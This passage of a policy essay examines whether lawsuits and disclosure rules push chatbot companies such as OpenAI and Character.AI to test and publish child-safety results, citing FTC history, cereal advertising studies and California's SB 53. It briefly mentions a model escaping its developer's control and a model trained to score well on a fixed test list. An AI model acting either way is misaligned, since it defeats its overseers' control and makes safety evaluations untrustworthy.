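In the model, a company with an 80% chance of passing gains 2 on average from testing. If a failed test would add 15 to its expected losses in later lawsuits, the average gain falls to 2 − (0.2 × 15) = −1, and the company stays silent. Lawyers can sometimes keep a test confidential by commissioning it themselves, but a company that later relies on the test to defend its advertising will generally have to hand it over.

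But a company can also face legal claims for not testing. Florida alleges that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without adequate safety testing was an unfair practice, a charge that doesn't depend on any advertisement. If leaving a product untested costs a company 4 in expected liability, staying silent without testing has a payoff of −4, and testing is better at −1. A company that finds a fault and fixes it before release is also in a far better position than Meta, whose internal research was damaging largely because of what the company did or didn't do afterward. So unfairness and negligence claims may do more than deception claims to get a company worried about liability to test.

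### What happened when the FTC began demanding evidence

The FTC's substantiation rule of the early 1970s is the closest thing to a historical experiment. Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, examined changes in how much companies advertised, which media they used, the wealth of media companies and the progress of new entrants. They concluded that the rule probably made advertising more credible.

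These are indirect measures. If people trust advertisements more, advertising should become more valuable, especially to a new company with no reputation. But trust could rise because companies tested their products more or because those with weak evidence dropped their claims, and a rise in trust doesn't show which happened.

Economists also disagreed about who benefited from the rule. Rubin (1997), in *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, contrasts Sauer and Leffler's result with Richard Higgins and Fred McChesney's finding that the rule mainly raised the profits of large advertising agencies. Leffler and Sauer had already questioned that finding in a paper for the FTC's *Consumer Protection Conference* of 1984. Higgins and McChesney had relied on four publicly traded agencies, whose share of the top 20 agencies' business fell from 23.5% in 1971 to 17.3% in 1974. Using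 annual data for 1965 to 1981, Leffler and Sauer found that the rule, if anything, reduced the largest agencies' business. Neither side had a very strong case, because the data covered so few years.

The same 1984 paper contains some evidence on whether unsupported claims became less common. In 1971 and 1972 the FTC demanded evidence for their claims from 148 companies in 11 industries, intending to make it public. The evidence was too technical to educate consumers, so the agency shifted toward suing individual companies over unsupported claims. These cases peaked between 1974 and 1976 and had nearly stopped by 1982.

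If fear of the FTC had been deterring bad claims, such claims should have become more common as the agency's cases dwindled. The advertising industry's own review body ruled 132 advertisements unacceptable in 1973–75, 143 in 1976–78 and 138 in 1979–81, so there seems to have been little change. This might mean that companies had learned to check their claims, or that the FTC had never had much effect on what they claimed. But the industry body's own monitoring was the largest source of its cases, so the steady count might mean only that it had enough staff to condemn about 45 advertisements a year.

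### What cereal companies did once they could make health claims

The breakfast cereal market offers evidence on what is lost when firms stay silent. In October 1984, Kellogg began stating on boxes and in advertisements that All-Bran was high in fiber and that the National Cancer Institute had linked fiber to a lower risk of cancer. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) effectively banned health claims on food, so the boxes violated its policy. Other cereal makers followed with their own claims.

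*Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling* (Ippolito and Mathios, 1989) compared cereal sales before and after Kellogg's campaign. From 1978 to 1984, people could learn about fiber only from the government and other general sources, and they didn't switch to high-fiber cereals. From 1985 to 1987, the average fiber content of the cereal people bought rose by 7%. Ippolito and Mathios estimated that advertising had led about two million more households to eat high-fiber cereal.

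New cereals introduced in those three years also had more fiber, averaging 2.59 grams per ounce, compared with 1.56 grams for cereals on the market in 1984. The USDA Economic Research Service points out that companies had been free to print fiber content on the box all along, so the explanation of why fiber mattered made the difference.

The advertising also reached people that official advice had missed. Among nonwhite women, the share eating cereal with more than 2 grams of fiber per ounce rose from 0.65% in spring 1985 to 4.36% a year later. Among smokers the share rose from 3.2% to 5.4%, while among nonsmokers it hardly changed.

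If a chatbot company has better parental alerts than its competitors but can't say so, parents have no reason to prefer it and the competitors have no reason to catch up. This is a good argument against rules that scare companies out of making true claims.

The study's evidence of cause is weaker than it first appears. Women also switched to higher-fiber bread, which companies had hardly advertised on health grounds. The fiber content of the bread an average woman chose rose by an estimated 8.3% in a year, compared with 15.1% for cereal. The study attributes the change in bread to a spillover from cereal advertising, but a general fashion for fiber would produce the same pattern and would explain some of the cereal result too. Fiber is also easy to measure in a laboratory, so cereal companies had little room to exaggerate.

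Later work on food advertising suggests that companies don't always respond to regulation by becoming vaguer. In a study for the FTC, economists Pauline Ippolito and Janis Pappalardo reviewed 11,647 advertisements from eight leading magazines between 1977 and 1997. They found a sustained shift toward specific claims such as "low fat," in place of or alongside general ones such as "nutritious." According to the summary in the FTC's *Economic Reports*, the content of advertising appeared to change along with rules and enforcement policies. Unlike any phrase about chatbot safety, "low fat" has had an official definition since the 1990s, so a company can know in advance whether it may use the phrase.

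### Do people treat silence as bad news?

According to one economic theory, silence isn't much of a problem. If five chatbots have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and none of the companies publishes its score, parents will assume that each chatbot is average, or 50. The companies with 90 and 70 are better than that, so they publish. Parents now assume that the silent ones average 30, so the company with 50 publishes. The remaining two average 20, so the company with 30 publishes as well. Only the company with 10 stays silent, and parents can infer that its chatbot is the least safe.

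Nearly all cereals with significant fiber came to list it on the box. Consumers Union, which publishes product reviews, measured the fiber in 59 cereals in 1986, when few boxes listed it. Ippolito and Mathios found that by spring 1988, 35 of the 58 cereals still on sale listed their fiber. Of the 23 that didn't, 21 had no significant fiber. The other two were a Swiss import with no nutrition label and a granola with one gram per serving.

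The theory works only if buyers care about the score, believe published scores and are suspicious of companies that don't publish. Each company must also know its own score. Nutrition labels were familiar and regulated by the government, which helped people believe them. Chatbots have no standard score, and a company may be silent because it never ran a test, so parents can't tell whether silence means bad results or no test.

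People may also not be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some players could reveal information to others or withhold it. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the players who received nothing failed to assume the worst, unless they got repeated feedback on how wrong they had been. Parents get almost no such feedback about a chatbot, because they don't see the conversations.

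Enforcement may make parents less suspicious. Rubin argues that occasional, well-publicized cases can lead consumers to overestimate how closely the government checks advertising. A mother who has read that ten states are suing OpenAI might reasonably assume somebody is now checking what chatbot companies tell her.

### What chatbot companies changed, and what came first

Character.AI and OpenAI both added protections for minors in 2025 and 2026, but lawsuits, official inquiries, new laws and business plans overlapped so much that it is hard to tell which of these led to the changes.

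| Date | Change | What happened shortly before or at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announces protections for minors | Sewell Setzer's mother sues the same day |
| September 16, 2025 | OpenAI announces plans for age prediction and parental controls | Adam Raine's parents sue in August; the FTC questions seven companies on September 10 |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The same events, and consultation with two attorneys general |
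| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for minors | Several private suits, questions from regulators, a new California law and a bill in the U.S. Senate |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave | 42 attorneys general write to AI companies that month |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI begins rolling out age prediction | The company is preparing to allow adult content |
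| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and says it has begun publishing test results for users under 18 | Florida sues and 42 attorneys general issue a subpoena in June; OpenAI files to sell shares to the public |

Private lawsuits best explain the earliest changes. Character.AI's first set came on the day a family sued, as eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes, and more than a year before any state sued. The company was presumably already preparing these protections, since it couldn't have built them in a day, but the suit or the expectation of one probably determined the timing.

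OpenAI had also indicated that it would add protections for teenagers before the FTC opened its inquiry, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) places the September 16 plan after the Raine lawsuit, which had drawn enormous press attention. The inquiry may have sped up OpenAI's changes, but it can't have been their original cause.

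State officials had influence apart from lawsuits. OpenAI said it worked on parental controls with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, among others. Both were then reviewing the company's plan to restructure, so it had an unusually good reason to listen to them.

In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Character.AI attributed its decision to end open-ended chats for minors partly to news reports and questions from regulators about how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*, puts more weight on the lawsuits. The day before the announcement, senators had also proposed banning companion chatbots for minors.

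Character.AI's decision shows that the model leaves out an important option, withdrawing the product. The company had been telling parents about filters and screen-time reports, and it could have spent money proving that they worked. Instead it withdrew the product from minors, who were about 10% of its 20 million users according to SiliconANGLE, and this removed most of the need to defend those claims. Withdrawal protects children better than an untested promise would, provided the company can tell who is a child, but it produces no evidence about whether a safer version was possible.

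Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the rollout came as the company prepared to allow adult content, which would be hard to do without a way to keep children out. OpenAI had announced the system four months earlier, so adult content may explain the timing of the rollout better than the decision to build the system. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) gives both reasons, protecting teenagers and being able to "treat adults like adults."

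The August 2026 changes are the ones state enforcement most plausibly caused, since OpenAI launched the teen product about two months after Florida's suit and the 42-state subpoena. But OpenAI had filed for its share sale days before the subpoena, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026), so it may also have wanted to reassure investors worried about lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. California's legislature was also considering the bill that became Adam's Law, which may have added pressure.

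The new product may help OpenAI in court, whatever its reason for introducing it. All the allegations in the October suits may concern events before August, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), so OpenAI can argue that the states are describing a product it has since replaced. In June, it answered the subpoena by citing age prediction and parental tools. Being able to cite safeguards in their defense gives firms an incentive to build them, though not necessarily to measure how well they work.

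None of these changes followed a court ruling against the company that made it. The record suggests that legal and public pressure together led companies to add safeguards, but it doesn't show that consumer protection enforcement alone would have been enough.

### Did the companies say less?

No study appears to have compared chatbot companies' advertising before and after the lawsuits, but OpenAI narrowed one promise on its own pages. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that if a teenager seemed to be in serious distress, "we will contact parents," unless they had opted out. In August 2026, OpenAI promised notifications "in limited high-risk situations."

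The later wording is safer for the company and more accurate, given how few alerts Common Sense Media's testers received. But it tells parents little, because "limited" could mean that OpenAI alerts them only to the worst dangers or that it misses many of them. OpenAI did admit on the 2025 page that the safeguards were "not foolproof," but the only specific mistake it mentioned when discussing alerts was a false alarm, which is less frightening than a missed danger.

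If anything, OpenAI's other claims became bolder. On the August launch page, it promised "stronger protections, on by default," and in October it responded to eight new lawsuits by calling its protections "industry-leading." It also still makes public claims about testing, although Florida accuses it of misleading the public on that subject. In a 2026 entry for Better Internet for Kids, a European online safety program, OpenAI says it will "rigorously test our models, both internally and with independent experts."

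There is little sign so far that firms are saying less. OpenAI has added qualifications in some places and new claims in others, and it says it now publishes some test results for users under 18. One explanation, based on the model, is that a safety claim may be worth much more than 10 to OpenAI because it is competing for families and schools, and no court has yet imposed a penalty. If a state wins a large penalty, companies' lawyers may become more cautious.

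### SB 53 and compulsory publication

California's SB 53 prevents some AI companies from staying silent about safety, though it addresses a different kind of harm. The law, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers," which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

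SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer may not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

This law does not cover a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time, because it addresses catastrophic risk. That means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps with weapons or escapes its developer's control.

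The combination of duties is still a useful model for children's safety. Under ordinary deception law, a company can avoid liability by deleting a page from its website. SB 53 requires the page and penalizes the company if the page is misleading. It also gives investigators a written standard to compare with the company's records. Florida has no such standard when it calls OpenAI's testing inadequate.

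But each company writes its own framework, and a framework that promises little is harder to violate, so companies may respond by saying less there instead. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the top category, and a far smaller share for OpenAI. A law of this kind can make a company describe the test it ran, but it can't ensure that the test is a good one.

### Remedies that would reward evidence

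**Mandatory disclosure** would extend the idea behind SB 53 to child safety. A state could require large chatbot companies to publish a few figures, such as how often the default settings fail on a shared set of dangerous test conversations, how many alerts reach parents, and how often age prediction mistakes a teenager for an adult. All of these companies would have to pay for the tests, so none could save money by staying silent, and one with good results might as well advertise them.

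Rubin thinks mandatory disclosures are generally unnecessary and often counterproductive, because companies with good news will report it anyway. That argument depends on buyers treating silence as bad news, which parents have trouble doing. Rubin does accept that governments can usefully create a common measure, as the FTC did for home insulation. He also thinks regulation is most useful for qualities that buyers can't judge even after using a product, and a chatbot's safety for children is a nearly perfect example.

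A more practical objection is that published figures may not help anyone. The FTC's evidence files of the early 1970s were too technical for consumers. A company could also train its model to do well on a fixed list of questions, so a regulator would need to keep some questions secret and change them regularly. Small companies might leave the market rather than pay, although a state could exempt them, as California does from some of the duties it imposes.

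A cheaper option would be to leave testing voluntary and publicize which companies haven't done it. A VoxEU column on the disclosure research argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company discloses nothing. An attorney general could do this with a web page listing the most popular chatbots and whether each has published tests of its teen settings. This would cost almost nothing and require no finding that any product is dangerous. It might work badly if companies ran easy tests just to improve their listing.

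**Independent audits** would help most with claims about a company's process, which outsiders can't check. An auditor can review release decisions and failed tests without publishing anything that helps a teenager get around a safeguard. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and the FTC alleged that Evolv helped shape its own outside validation. A state could reduce that risk by assigning the auditor. Audits also take time, so a report may describe a model the company has already replaced.

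**Safe harbors** are meant to reduce companies' fear that testing will produce evidence against them. A state could promise not to seek deception penalties from a company that runs an approved test, publishes the full results and describes them accurately in its advertising. For the company with an 80% chance of passing, the risk that a bad result would be used in court cut the value of testing from 2 to −1. A safe harbor that removed this risk completely would make testing worthwhile again.

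A safe harbor for companies that publish their test results would remove only part of their legal risk, because injured families could still sue and use the results. They should be able to, since a company that learns its chatbot encourages self-harm and releases it anyway shouldn't gain immunity by publishing the results. A narrow safe harbor, covering only penalties for advertising claims that match the published results, would preserve these lawsuits but reassure companies less.

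The federal children's privacy rule provides a precedent, since it treats companies as complying if they follow an industry program approved by the FTC. In 2021 one such program, run by Aristotle International, lost its approval after FTC staff questioned whether it was monitoring its members properly. The operator of a child-safety program would have the same incentive to go easy on the companies that pay for it.

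**Orders requiring published tests** would apply only to companies that a regulator has already caught or settled with. The FTC's usual order doesn't require testing. Evolv, for example, needs evidence only for what it says about its scanners' performance, so it can comply by saying nothing. An order against a chatbot company could require the company to test its teen settings every year and publish the results, whether or not it advertises those settings. Texas took a small step in this direction when it made Pieces Technologies explain its error rates or have an auditor support them.

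A company that has misled parents has a weak argument against having to tell them the truth, and the regulator can write the test around the promise that failed. But the company's competitors could stay silent, which might give the company a reason to support the same duty for everyone. After its August settlement, Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar protections, according to the Associated Press, and OpenAI is now making a similar appeal.
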